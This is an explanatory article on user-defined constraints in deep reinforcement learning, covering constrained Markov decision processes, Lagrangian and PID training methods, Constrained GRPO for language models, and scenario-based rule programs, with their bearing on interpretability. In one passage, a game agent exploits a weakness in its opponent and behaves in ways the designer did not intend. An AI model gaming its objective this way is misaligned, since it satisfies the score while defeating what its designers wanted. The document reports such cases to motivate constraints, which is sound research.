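# User-defined constraints in deep reinforcement learning and the interpretability of sequential decisions

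## What deep reinforcement learning is and what a user's constraint adds

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. The program, or agent, observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number that scores the result. Over many attempts, it learns to make its total score as high as possible. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network holds what the agent has learned. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists applications in games, robotics, data-centre cooling, finance and the fine-tuning of large language models.

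A neural network does not produce a readable explanation of its decisions. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to let a person give the agent explicit rules, called constraints, that are separate from the score. A constraint can be a limit on how often the agent may do something, a short program, a logical formula, or a plain sentence. Its main purpose is usually safety, but many papers add that explicit rules make the agent interpretable, meaning easier for people to understand.

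### The Markov decision process

For example, a delivery robot in an office building might carry parcels from the loading dock to desks on the far side of the floor. It can take the short route through an area where staff work, or a longer corridor around that area.

The standard mathematical description of such a problem is the Markov decision process. Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett (2023), in *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making*, define it by four parts:

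- The *states* are the possible situations. For the robot, a state might record its position, whether it has a parcel on board and whether anyone is in the staff area.
- The *actions* are what the agent can do, such as moving one step in some direction or waiting.
- The *transition function* gives the probability of each next state after an action. The robot may try to roll forward and find somebody standing in the way.
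- The *reward function* gives the score for taking an action in a state, for instance a bonus for handing over the parcel and a small deduction for every step on the way.

The name refers to the Markov property, a simplifying assumption that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

A *policy*, written π, is a mapping from states to actions, or from states to probabilities of actions. The *return* is the total reward over an episode, here one delivery. Most researchers shrink later rewards slightly with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so the quantity the agent tries to maximise is the expected discounted return:

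$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[R(s_0, a_0) + \gamma\,R(s_1, a_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2, a_2) + \dots\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ stands for the average over the trips that the policy π produces, and $R(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward at step t. The agent usually knows neither the transition function nor the reward function beforehand, so it has to learn by trial and error.

Nashed and colleagues contrast this with systems that treat each decision on its own, such as a program that scores one loan application and then the next. In a sequential problem, the value of a move depends on what it leads to. Turning into the corridor brings the robot no immediate reward, but it may lead to one many steps later.

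### Why the learned policy is hard to read

If the building were very small, an engineer could store the robot's policy as a table with one row per state. A robot with a camera meets far too many states for that, so a neural network replaces the table. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) describes two common designs, in which the network either computes the action directly or estimates how much return each action will bring. Both designs compute with a long list of numerical weights, which has no entry for "staff area". Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, explain that most numbers in a written formula have a meaning attached, whereas the numbers in a deep network either have none or lose it a few layers from the input.

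Sequential decisions are also harder to interpret because somebody who watches the robot turn at the fork sees the action but not the later event that makes it worthwhile. Printing out the numbers behind the choice does not help much. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026), a thesis on how people learn what a robot will do, reports that earlier attempts to show people an agent's rewards and costs directly overwhelmed them when the policy or the environment was complex.

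### One reward, several intentions

The manager of the building wants fast deliveries, undisturbed staff and a robot that never gets stranded with an empty battery. A Markov decision process has only one reward, so someone must combine these goals into a single number. Nashed and colleagues give a similar example of a power plant that has to supply neighbourhoods cheaply, avoid outages and waste little surplus. The usual approach is to subtract a weighted penalty for each unwanted event, but weights are a poor way to express intentions. When the robot cuts through the staff area, an observer cannot tell whether the penalty was too small, training failed to find the better route, or the designer considered an occasional crossing acceptable.

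Setting the weights is hard even for specialists. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) tested this on a simulated navigation task from video-game development. The agent had to reach a goal while meeting up to three requirements: look at a marker 90% of the time, stay off forbidden terrain 99% of the time, and keep some energy in reserve 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty weights per requirement and trained a separate agent for every combination. With only the marker requirement, all seven agents met it and many also did well at the task. With two requirements, two of 49 agents met both and did well at the task. With three requirements, none of the 343 agents met them all while doing well at the task.

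That result comes from one task and a coarse grid of weights, and Roy and colleagues concede that expertise or a better search method would make the weights easier to find. The searches also differed both in the number of requirements and in how much those requirements conflicted with the goal. Looking at a marker hardly interferes with walking to a goal, but the forbidden terrain lay in the way. Weights are harder to choose when intentions conflict, as they do for the robot at the fork. Setting a very high penalty does not solve this. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020) warn in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* that large penalties can destabilise training and produce an agent that does not move.

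### The constrained Markov decision process

The alternative is to leave the reward for the task and to state each requirement separately. A *constrained Markov decision process* adds one or more cost functions $C_k$ to the ordinary kind. Each cost counts violations of one constraint; for the robot, a cost might count the steps it spends inside the staff area. Each cost also has a *budget* $d_k$, the most that the user allows on average per episode. With $J_{C_k}(\pi)$ for the expected discounted total of cost k, the problem becomes

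$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_k}(\pi) \le d_k \ \text{ for every } k.$$

The budgets divide policies into feasible ones, which respect all of them, and the rest. The agent looks for the highest return among the feasible policies, and a faster route through the staff area counts for nothing if it breaks the budget. (Training algorithms still use weights inside, commonly the self-adjusting ones known as Lagrange multipliers, but the user no longer has to choose them.)

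Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that a penalty weight has no meaning on its own, because it only weighs one quantity against others that may have different units. A user who states a limit instead makes a claim about the finished system that is either true or false, and others can check it, report it and object to it. Anyone who relaxes the requirement then has to change the stated limit, whereas lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement but looks like routine tuning. Ramirez and colleagues restrict the argument to non-negotiable requirements and accept that penalties may suit mere preferences better. They add that a model that meets a limit on its training data can still violate it on new data.

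However, users can understand the limit only if they understand its units. Roy and colleagues point out that users often cannot guess a sensible limit, and that other researchers first trained an agent without constraints to find the range of its costs. Roy and colleagues instead define each cost by whether a named behaviour occurs at a step. After rescaling, the limit is the maximum frequency of that behaviour, so a person can agree or disagree with a limit such as "on forbidden terrain at most 1% of the time".

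Constraints can also make an agent less predictable. An ordinary Markov decision process always has a best policy that is deterministic, so the robot would do the same thing every time it reached the fork in the same state. Once a budget applies, the best policy may have to act at random, as Roy and colleagues note. Suppose the budget is too tight for the robot to cross on every trip, but some of it is left over if the robot always goes round. The best policy may then be to choose a route by tossing a weighted coin at the fork, which keeps the robot within its budget but makes its next choice impossible to predict with certainty.

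### Soft and hard constraints

Wachi and colleagues collect seven ways in which researchers express rules such as "keep out of the staff area" mathematically, and these permit quite different behaviour. One caps the average total cost of an episode, as above. Another caps the probability that the agent enters a forbidden state at any point in the episode. Others apply at every step, either on average or with probability 1, and the threshold may vary with time, as a speed limit does along a road.

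The most important division among them is between soft and hard constraints. The agent pursues a *soft* constraint in training, or has to meet it only on average, so single actions may still break it. A *hard* constraint is one that some mechanism enforces on every action, as far as the mechanism's model is correct. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) adds a middle level for constraints that hold with a stated probability, and places average-cost limits at the lowest level, next to penalties. The reason, given in *Safe Score Matching* (2026), is that such a limit covers an aggregate, so even the best policy can satisfy it while individual runs violate the condition. A robot that goes around the staff area on most trips but occasionally lingers among the desks may be well within its limit. A hard constraint would rule that out, but if the map it relies on is out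 of date, the robot can still drive into the staff area while passing every check.

Authors do not use "hard" and "soft" consistently. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, the game company Ubisoft's web summary of work by Roy and colleagues, describes average-cost constraints as "hard". *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a constraint hard when the budget equals the lowest cost that any run could have, commonly zero, and soft when the budget is higher. This is reasonable because costs that are never negative can average zero only if violations have probability zero. But the definition describes the problem as stated, and a network trained to a near-zero average may still violate the constraint. A reader who sees a constraint called "hard" should therefore check how it is enforced.

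### Constraints on what the agent does and on how its policy is written

Besides constraining behaviour, users can constrain the form of the policy, for example by requiring a short list of if-then rules or a small decision tree instead of a large neural network. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) defines an interpretable model as one that obeys domain-specific constraints that make it easier for people to understand, and counts the choice of a decision tree as such a constraint.

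The two sorts of constraint are independent. A robot controlled by a neural network may never enter the staff area even though no one can read the network, and a readable three-line program may send the robot straight through. The right form doesn't guarantee readability either, since a decision tree can have thousands of branches. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokio, 2026) requires a policy to be compact enough for people to read and simulate.

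### Who the user is

Papers on constraints describe benefits to "the user", a term that covers at least three kinds of people. One is the reinforcement learning engineer, who writes cost functions and runs the training. Another is the domain expert, such as the building manager, who knows when the staff area is busy and why it matters but has never seen a reward function. The third is the layperson who meets the robot in a doorway.

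Roy and colleagues refer to an engineer, a designer and an end user, but their experiments measure only simulated agents. The results bear on how much work the engineer saves and leave open what the end user understands. A result for the engineer does not carry over to the manager, and still less to the person in the doorway. Yang and colleagues recommend constraints in everyday language for machine learning experts, system developers and owners of household robots. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, are more definite about their user, who also has a delivery robot and knows how it should behave but cannot write the rule in formal notation. They design their method so that this person only has to judge examples and answer questions because, they argue, non-experts cannot be expected to tell whether a finished formula captures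 what they meant.

### Interpretability, explanation and three abilities to test

*A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Glanois et al., 2021) distinguishes *interpretability* from *explainability*. It treats interpretability as a passive quality of a model that a person can understand by looking at the model itself. Explainability is active, because something outside the model produces an account of what the model did, usually after training. If the robot runs on a short list of rules, the list is interpretable. If it runs on a neural network and a second program reports which part of the camera image mattered most, that report is an explanation. Rudin and colleagues warn that such explanations can mislead because they may misrepresent the original model.

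Glanois and colleagues stress that both notions depend on the observer, since an end user, a system designer and a legislator may need quite different things. Neither has an agreed measure. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) finds common ground among researchers in *simulatability*, which relates to whether a person can work out the action from the state. A very deep decision tree fails that standard, while a network with a handful of nodes may meet it.

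A budget on time in the staff area is a short, readable statement about behaviour that the policy may or may not satisfy. It fits neither category neatly, because it leaves the network as opaque as before and does not explain any particular turn. To find out what such a statement does for people, researchers have to give them tasks that use it, and three abilities can readily be tested this way.

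*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) suggests asking people to predict the agent's next action or to pick its current goal from a list. Predictions of the next action are easy to score, but people can sometimes guess it, and in an episode of hundreds of steps, a single action reveals little about the agent's larger plan.

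Checking an agent's rules involves two tasks that are easy to confuse. *Verification* checks whether the agent meets the written rule, and software can often do it. *Validation* checks whether the written rule captures what the user wants, which needs a person. For example, the manager might want the robot not to disturb people at work, and write the rule "stay out of the staff area". A robot that never enters that area passes verification. But if staff also hold meetings in the corridor, the rule doesn't capture what the manager wants, and verification can't reveal this.

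Gyevnar and Towers propose asking which change in the situation would have led the agent to act differently. For example, if a robot took a detour around an area, would it have crossed the area had it been empty? Someone who answers correctly understands part of the reason for the detour.

All three have right and wrong answers. Gyevnar and Towers complain that studies of explanation often ask people how well they feel they understand. Their answers are opinions and may be a poor measure of what they can do.

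Few studies have collected even people's opinions of constraints. Siu and colleagues searched the literature from 2012 to 2022 on temporal logic, a formal language for rules about order and time. They found 25 papers that presented such rules as interpretable, and in none of them had anyone but the authors tried to interpret the rules. A rule that excludes some behaviour does not tell the reader which of the remaining behaviours the policy will choose, though it is reasonable to think such rules interpretable, since people can at least read them. Explicit constraints make an agent easier to understand if people who can see the constraints predict, check or explain the agent better than people who cannot.

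## Training an agent to stay within a cost budget

A constrained Markov decision process specifies what the user wants, but not how to find the best policy within the budgets. The most common way to do this is the Lagrangian method, which assigns each budget a penalty weight and adjusts it during training. The delivery robot's problem is a useful test case because it is small enough to solve by hand.

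### The robot's best policy

Suppose a trip by the short route earns a return of 10 and crosses the staff area once, while a trip by the long route earns 6 and never crosses. The manager allows an average of 0.2 crossings per trip. If the robot takes the short route with probability p, its expected return is 10p + 6(1 − p), or 6 + 4p, and its expected cost is p crossings. The return grows with p, so the robot should use the whole budget and take the short route on one trip in five, for an average return of 6.8.

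Always taking the short route would exceed the budget, and always taking the long one would earn only 6, so the robot needs the weighted coin toss at the fork. *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues, 2019) calls a policy that makes one such toss per episode a mixed policy.

### From a budget to a penalty weight

The Lagrangian method combines the return and the costs into one quantity:

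$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \sum_k \lambda_k \left(J_{C_k}(\pi) - d_k\right), \qquad \lambda_k \ge 0$$

Each $\lambda_k$ is the Lagrange multiplier for one constraint, and the bracket holds the amount by which the policy exceeds that budget. The problem is then

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda).$$

This problem has the same solution as the constrained problem. If a policy exceeds a budget, the bracket for that budget is positive, and increasing its multiplier lowers $\mathcal{L}$ without limit. If the policy stays within every budget, no bracket is positive, so the lowest value of $\mathcal{L}$ is the return. Maximising over policies therefore gives the highest return among the policies that stay within every budget.

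Training works in the opposite order. The agent looks for the best policy under the current multipliers, and training then adjusts the multipliers to lower the best value the agent can achieve. In principle, both orders give the same value for constrained reinforcement learning, according to a 2019 proof by Santiago Paternain and colleagues cited in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025).

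While the multipliers stay fixed, the terms $\lambda_k d_k$ are the same for every policy. The agent therefore faces an ordinary Markov decision process with the reward $R - \sum_k \lambda_k C_k$, and any standard algorithm can train it. To adjust a multiplier, training uses the slope of $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to $\lambda_k$, which is $-(J_{C_k} - d_k)$. A small step down that slope gives the update

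$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_{C_k}(\pi) - d_k)\right),$$

where η is a step size. The penalty grows while the agent is over budget and shrinks while it is under. The maximum with zero prevents a negative multiplier, which would reward violations.

For the robot, the Lagrangian is

$$6 + 4p - \lambda(p - 0.2) = 6 + 0.2\lambda + (4 - \lambda)p.$$

When λ is below 4, the best choice is p = 1, and the value is 10 − 0.8λ. When λ is above 4, the best choice is p = 0, and the value is 6 + 0.2λ. The two lines meet at λ = 4, where the value reaches its minimum of 6.8, the same return as before. At that multiplier, a short trip is worth 10 − 4 = 6, the same as a long one. The penalised reward is therefore the same for every p, and only the budget determines that one trip in five should be short.

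### One round of PPO-Lagrangian

PPO-Lagrangian applies this method to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. The documentation of SafePO, a software library for safe reinforcement learning, gives numbers for one step in SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*. With those numbers, a training round runs as follows:

1. The agent follows its current policy for a batch of episodes and records the reward and the cost at every step. Spoor and colleagues use batches of 20,000 steps.
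2. The program averages the total cost per episode. In the SafePO example, the average is 50 and the budget is 25.
3. The multiplier moves in proportion to the difference. It starts at 0.001 with a step size of 0.035, so the plain update raises it to 0.001 + 0.035 × 25 = 0.876.
4. Two additional networks, called critics, estimate future reward and future cost. The program uses them to compute two *advantages* for each recorded action: how much more reward, and how much more cost, the action brings than the policy's average in that state.
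5. The program subtracts λ times the cost advantage from the reward advantage and divides the result by 1 + λ. With λ at 0.876, reward has a weight of 0.53 and cost a weight of 0.47. The division keeps the updates from becoming very large when λ is large.
6. PPO makes actions with a positive combined advantage more likely and the others less likely. The next round begins with the changed policy.

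An engineer still has to choose the multiplier's starting value and step size. *Lagrangian Methods*, in the documentation for another such library, OmniSafe, warns that the results are sensitive to both. Large values can lead to low reward, and small ones to violations of the cost limit.

### Why the cost oscillates

Suppose that the robot finds the best route for the current multiplier in every round, and that η is 0.5. The multiplier starts at zero, so the robot crosses on every trip. This exceeds the budget by 0.8, so the multiplier rises by 0.4 per round. Once the multiplier passes 4, the robot switches to the long route. It is now 0.2 under budget, so the multiplier falls by 0.1 per round until the short route is best again. In the long run, the robot takes the short route in one round out of five, which matches the budget on average. But the policy in each round either always crosses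 or never does, so an engineer who stops training gets a policy that does one or the other.

A neural network changes more gradually and can settle on probabilities in between, but delay still causes oscillation. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the multiplier is in effect a running sum of all past excesses over the budget. Control engineers call this integral control. The sum is at its peak when the cost comes down to the budget, so the penalty keeps pushing the cost lower. It weakens only after the agent has spent some time under budget, and by then the cost may be about to rise again.

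These swings matter most when the agent learns in the real world. A robot training in the actual building would drive through the staff area on many early trips, regardless of the budget. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) therefore advises against the Lagrangian method where safety is crucial during training.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, calculate the multiplier using proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, a method common in industrial controllers. The calculation uses three quantities: the current excess over the budget, the sum of past excesses, and the rate at which the cost is changing. The current excess raises the penalty at once and lets it drop as soon as the agent improves. The rate of change raises the penalty while the cost is still climbing towards the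 budget.

PID control has three settings, and Zhang and colleagues find that good values rarely carry over between tasks. Their newer controller also estimates outside disturbances and starts with a loose budget that tightens smoothly to the stated one. They report up to 74% fewer violations on standard benchmarks. Spoor and colleagues found in 2,480 training runs that neither the plain update nor PID control was consistently better, although they tried only one combination of PID settings and left out the rate-of-change term.

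*Constrained policy optimisation*, which Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, searches at every update for the small policy change that most improves the estimated return while keeping the estimated cost within budget. Miryoosefi and colleagues describe its aim as approximately satisfying the constraints throughout learning. The satisfaction is approximate because the estimates come from samples and are reliable only near the current policy. A simpler alternative, which the benchmark *CRAX* (2026) includes as CRPO, uses no multiplier. It improves the reward when the estimated cost is within budget and reduces the cost otherwise.

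### The multiplier as an exchange rate

The final value of the multiplier shows the user how much the best return would rise per unit of extra budget. For example, if the manager raises the budget from 0.2 to 0.3 crossings per trip, the robot's best return rises from 6.8 to 7.2. That is a gain of 0.4 for an extra 0.1 crossings, or 4 per crossing, which is the value of λ.

A multiplier of zero means the budget has no effect on the best policy. This would happen if the manager allowed one or more crossings per trip, since the robot would not cross more than once even without a budget. If no policy can meet the budget, the multiplier keeps growing, and Ramirez and colleagues recommend watching for this as a sign of an impossible constraint. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) interprets multipliers the same way for individual states in automated driving, where zero marks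 a safe state, a finite value the boundary, and a very large value a state from which the car cannot stay safe.

The exchange rate between return and cost can change with the budget, so a single multiplier describes it only near one budget. Spoor and colleagues trained agents with 25 fixed multipliers on each of eight simulated tasks and plotted return against cost. The slope of the curve is the extra return per unit of allowed cost. In one task, where a simulated robot moves in a circle, the curve was steep up to a cost of about 20 and nearly flat beyond it. Tightening the limit from 150 to 100 would reduce return only a little, while tightening it from 20 to 10 would reduce it a lot. For a simulated hopping robot with a speed limit, the curve was steep below a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again.

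The robot's multiplier of 4 means four units of reward per crossing, which helps the manager only if a unit of reward has a practical meaning, such as a minute saved. Many programs also rescale the multiplier. Spoor and colleagues, for example, balance the sizes of the reward and cost updates during training, so their multiplier no longer equals the slope of the curve. Anyone who wants the exchange rate has to undo this scaling or, more reliably, train agents at two nearby budgets and compare their returns.

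### Fixed penalties

The robot example also shows why a fixed penalty is a poor substitute for a budget. With a penalty of 3.9 per crossing, a short trip is worth 6.1 and a long one 6, so the robot always crosses. With a penalty of 4.1, a short trip is worth 5.9, so the robot never crosses. An engineer who raises the penalty sees the crossing rate stay at 1 until the penalty reaches 4, then drop to 0 above it. At exactly 4, the robot is indifferent between the two trips, so even that penalty does not hold the rate to the 0.2 that the manager allowed.

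Ramirez and colleagues prove that for some problems, no fixed penalty makes the right solution even tie for best, as a penalty of 4 does in the robot's case. In their example, they minimise cos(x) for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin(x) at or below a limit ε between 0 and 1. The best solution lies where sin(x) equals ε. If a fixed penalty c · sin(x) replaces the limit, the minimum is at π/2 for c below 1, which violates the constraint, and at 0 for c above 1, which over-satisfies it. At c = 1, the minima are at both ends, and the constrained solution is still not among them. The plain Lagrangian update fails to converge on this problem too, but once they added a term for the current excess, as in PID control, the method found the right answer at every limit they tested.

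Ramirez and colleagues also compared the two approaches on a classification task that required an average predicted probability of at least 70% for one class. None of 20 penalty weights, spread over six orders of magnitude, came within one percentage point of the target. The Lagrangian method came that close with 15 of the same 20 values used as step sizes. It reached 84% accuracy, against 74% for the penalty that came closest to the target. They acknowledge that a finer search would probably find a suitable weight, but argue that a poorly chosen weight changes the problem being solved, while a poorly chosen step size makes training slower or less exact.

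*A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) similarly compares learned multipliers with several fixed ones, for a reinforcement learning agent that must follow power demand within temperature limits. The agent with learned multipliers violated the limits least often. Early in training it followed demand closely but broke the limits. Later, as the multipliers grew, it followed demand only where the limits allowed.

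Fixed penalties have a better case when the rule permits no violations at all. If the manager wanted zero crossings, any penalty above 4 would do, and the only difficulty would be finding out that 4 is the threshold. Ni, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control*, show how to calculate such thresholds. In their setting, agents earn a bonus α for completing a task, pay a weighted cost for effort, and receive a penalty if they break a constraint, which also ends the episode. Two conditions make the best policy under this reward the best policy for the original problem:

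- The penalty must be larger than α, so that even an agent that finishes and breaks the rule in the same step makes a loss.
- The weight on effort must be less than α/τ, where τ is the highest total effort that a rule-abiding policy needs. Finishing within the rules is then always worth more than nothing.

Nobody knows τ beforehand, so the engineer first trains agents on two simpler problems. One set of agents must finish as fast as possible without the constraint, and then a second set must finish as fast as possible while satisfying it. Each solution provides a number used in the next reward.

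Ni and colleagues tested the method on three simulated agents that had to cover three landmarks without colliding. The calculation gave a penalty of 12.5 when the aim was to finish quickly. A penalty of 1.25 produced more collisions, while 125 prevented collisions but left more landmarks uncovered and made the agents slower. These results come from three random seeds, and the proofs apply only to systems without randomness. Ni and colleagues call the design interpretable because an engineer can give a reason for each weight, but they did not test whether engineers understood the rewards better. The method also cannot express what the manager wants, because it has no way to specify a budget of 0.2.

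### Behaviour requirements for game characters

Roy and colleagues developed their version of the Lagrangian method for computer-controlled game characters, which have to look natural as well as reach their goals. They describe one agent that crossed a complex map but kept jumping and swinging its view for no reason. Another, trained for the fighting game *For Honor*, learned to run away and ambush its opponent. This exploited a weakness in the opponent's program but was not what the designer intended.

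The designer writes each requirement as a yes/no test, which can be any short program (see the next section), and limits how often the behaviour may occur. For example, a 10% limit on jumping lets the character jump when it must but not constantly. To require a behaviour, the designer reverses the test. This avoids a known problem with bonuses and penalties: an agent may prolong an episode to collect more bonuses or end it early to escape penalties.

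Several requirements at once caused two difficulties. If the agent takes a long time to discover how to meet one of them, its multiplier grows until the updates become so large that training collapses. Roy and colleagues therefore turn the multipliers into shares of a fixed total:

$$\lambda_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{a_0} + \sum_{j} e^{z_j}}, \qquad \lambda_0 = 1 - \sum_k \lambda_k$$

Training adjusts the numbers $z_k$, while $a_0$ is a fixed reference value. The share left for the reward is $\lambda_0$, and the exchange rate is now the ratio $\lambda_k / \lambda_0$. The delivery robot's multiplier of 4 therefore corresponds to shares of 0.8 for crossings and 0.2 for reward. A test of this change first required an agent never to touch the ground, which was impossible, then replaced that requirement with a feasible one after 7.5 million steps. Performance collapsed with ordinary multipliers, but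 training stayed stable with shares.

The shares make the other difficulty worse, because while the agent is still violating several constraints, the constraints take up nearly all the weight and leave almost none for the task. The agent can then settle into a policy that obeys every rule and achieves nothing. Roy and colleagues counter this by adding a constraint that the agent must reach its goal in at least 99% of episodes. Success is rare at first and so gives little guidance. They therefore weight the ordinary reward, which also credits progress towards the goal, by its own share or the success constraint's share, whichever is larger. They call this a bootstrap constraint.

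They tested the method in the small simulated arena where they had searched over penalty weights, this time with five requirements. As before, the agent had to look at the marker, stay off the forbidden terrain (lava) and keep energy in reserve. It also had to spend at most 40% of the time off the ground and at most 1% of it above a speed limit.

Agents given one requirement at a time met it and solved the task, though avoiding lava slowed their learning. An agent with no requirements learned the task quickly but violated all five. An agent with all five requirements and no success constraint met them but failed to reach its goal. Adding the success constraint produced agents that met the requirements and reached the goal, and the bootstrap version learned faster. The curves average five training runs.

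A second test used a much larger map with buildings, mountains and pads that throw the agent into the air. The agent met four requirements and completed the task after up to 50 million steps. For this test, Roy and colleagues cut the step size for the Lagrangian multipliers from 0.03 to 0.00005 and lowered the success target from 99% to 80%, although Ubisoft's summary of their work reports success without any change to the method's settings. The method evidently still needs some tuning by an engineer, even if the designer's part stays simple.

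The result looks strong beside the earlier search, which found no satisfactory agent among 343 with only three requirements. But each agent in that search trained for 3 million steps, compared with 10 million for the agents with five requirements, so some of the penalty-trained agents might have improved with more training. Even so, one run of 10 million steps takes far less computation than 343 runs of 3 million, and the designer can choose the targets without knowing how the reward works.

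Roy and colleagues let the agent in the arena observe how often it had shown each behaviour so far in the episode. Its choices can therefore depend on how much of its allowance it has already used. A player who sees only the current scene cannot know this, which could affect how they interpret the agent's choices.

### Constrained GRPO

Roger Girgis, a co-author of that work, has since helped to apply yes/no costs and target rates to fine-tuning large language models. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular algorithm that does not use a critic. GRPO samples a group of attempts from the same starting point and scores each attempt by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average.

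Constrained GRPO standardises the reward and each cost separately, then applies the multipliers. Girgis and colleagues show that subtracting the weighted costs from the reward before standardising distorts the multipliers, because the effective weight of a cost then depends on how much that cost varies within the group. If half the attempts violate a rule, the standard deviation of its yes/no cost is 0.5. If one attempt in 16 does, it is about 0.24, and the same multiplier counts for about half as much relative to the reward. Combining the terms first also makes them share one divisor, so changing one multiplier alters the effect of the others.

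In a small grid world with lava and a battery, both versions had limits of 1% on time in lava and 1% on time with low charge. The version that combined the terms before standardising them drove violations almost to zero and kept them there, much as a penalty above 4 does with the delivery robot. When the terms were standardised separately, violations rose towards the limits, so the agent used its budget, and results varied less between runs.

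Girgis and colleagues also fine-tuned a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters to plan routes for a car. They set targets of 99% for avoiding at-fault collisions, staying in the drivable area and driving in the right direction. The table gives results on difficult test scenes. The overall score ranges from 0 to 1 and is 0 for any scene in which the car breaks one of these rules or ignores a traffic light.

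| Training method | Score, real scenes | Score, synthetic scenes | Kept to drivable area, real scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 0.444 | 78.9% |
| GRPO, equal fixed weights | 0.490 | 0.370 | 66.1% |
| GRPO, fixed weights informed by earlier behaviour | 0.623 | 0.385 | 76.5% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.737 | 0.536 | 89.1% |
| Constrained GRPO, terms combined first | 0.743 | 0.436 | 88.7% |
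| Constrained GRPO, terms standardised separately | 0.774 | 0.516 | 92.8% |

The fixed-weight rows also use separate standardisation, so the difference between them and the last row comes mainly from the learned multipliers. Girgis and colleagues tried only two sets of fixed weights, and a wider search might have found better ones. PPO-Lagrangian, the older method, did slightly better on the synthetic scenes. None of the methods reached the 99% target for the drivable area, and the best model reached only 83% on the synthetic scenes, so the stated limit does not describe how the trained car behaves.

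In another experiment, on school mathematics problems, the reward favoured short answers, and correctness was one of the constraints. With a model of 7 billion parameters, Constrained GRPO answered 88.7% of the problems correctly, compared with 76.8% for a recent method with several rewards and 89.1% for PPO-Lagrangian. Girgis and colleagues explain that they use the correctness threshold to stop the model from giving up correctness for brevity, and that they still value correctness above it. The threshold therefore serves to guide training and does not represent the level of correctness a user would accept.

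The budget can also lose its plain meaning when other signals influence the multiplier. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) adds a score from a vision-language model to the update for PPO-Lagrangian. The multiplier then responds to

$$g = (J_C - d) + \eta_2\,(\bar{c}_{\text{vlm}} - \tau),$$

where $\bar{c}_{\text{vlm}}$ is the model's average score for a prompt about unwanted situations, τ is a reference level and $\eta_2$ sets the influence of the score. If training settles with a positive multiplier, g must be close to zero, so the agent's cost settles at $d - \eta_2(\bar{c}_{\text{vlm}} - \tau)$ instead of d. With a budget of 25 and a second term of 5, for instance, the agent would stay near 20. If the score fell below its reference level, the agent could settle above the budget that the user wrote down.

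## Rules written as short programs

The yes/no tests that turn behaviour into costs can be programs that store the agent's recent actions. A test that checks one step at a time can enforce "stay out of the staff area", but not "do not turn right straight after turning left". Scenario-based programming, a software engineering method that predates deep reinforcement learning, suits rules that depend on earlier steps. Researchers in Israel and Italy have used it to constrain agents since 2022.

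### Scenarios and events

A scenario-based program consists of small, independent programs called scenarios, each covering one thing the system should do or avoid. They run side by side and coordinate through events. At every step, each scenario declares:

- the events it *requests*, because they would carry out its part of the job
- the events it *waits for*, because it has to react when they happen
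- the events it *blocks*.

The system then picks one event that at least one scenario requests and no scenario blocks. Scenarios that requested or waited for that event move on and update their declarations, while the rest stay where they are.

*Scenario-Assisted Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yerushalmi, Amir and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a water tank. When the water is low, one scenario requests three portions of hot water and another requests three of cold. The portions can arrive in any order, so the temperature may swing. A third scenario fixes this, without changes to the first two, by blocking cold water until a hot portion has gone in, then blocking hot water until a cold one has, and so on. Rules can also involve time. *BPjs* (2018), which describes a tool for writing such programs, gives the example of an air conditioner that must stay off for at least a minute. The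 scenario waits for the "off" event, then blocks the "on" event until it has counted 60 one-second ticks.

### From a blocked action to a cost

An engineer applies such rules to a learning agent by matching each of the agent's actions to an event and running the scenarios alongside training. An ordinary scenario program prevents blocked events, but during training the agent can still take a blocked action, and the block only marks it as a violation.

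Yerushalmi and colleagues applied a fixed penalty to each rule violation. They worked with Aurora, an agent that controls how fast a computer sends data into a network, to stop it from crowding out other senders. Their one scenario was meant to block a third consecutive increase in the sending rate. When an increase was blocked, the agent received a penalty of 4.5 instead of the normal reward for that step. Violations fell from 9–11% of steps to about 0.34%, and the agent reached a similar reward, but it needed about 40,000 training epochs instead of about 3,000. The penalty needed tuning because values below 2 had too little effect and values above 10 disrupted learning of the main task.

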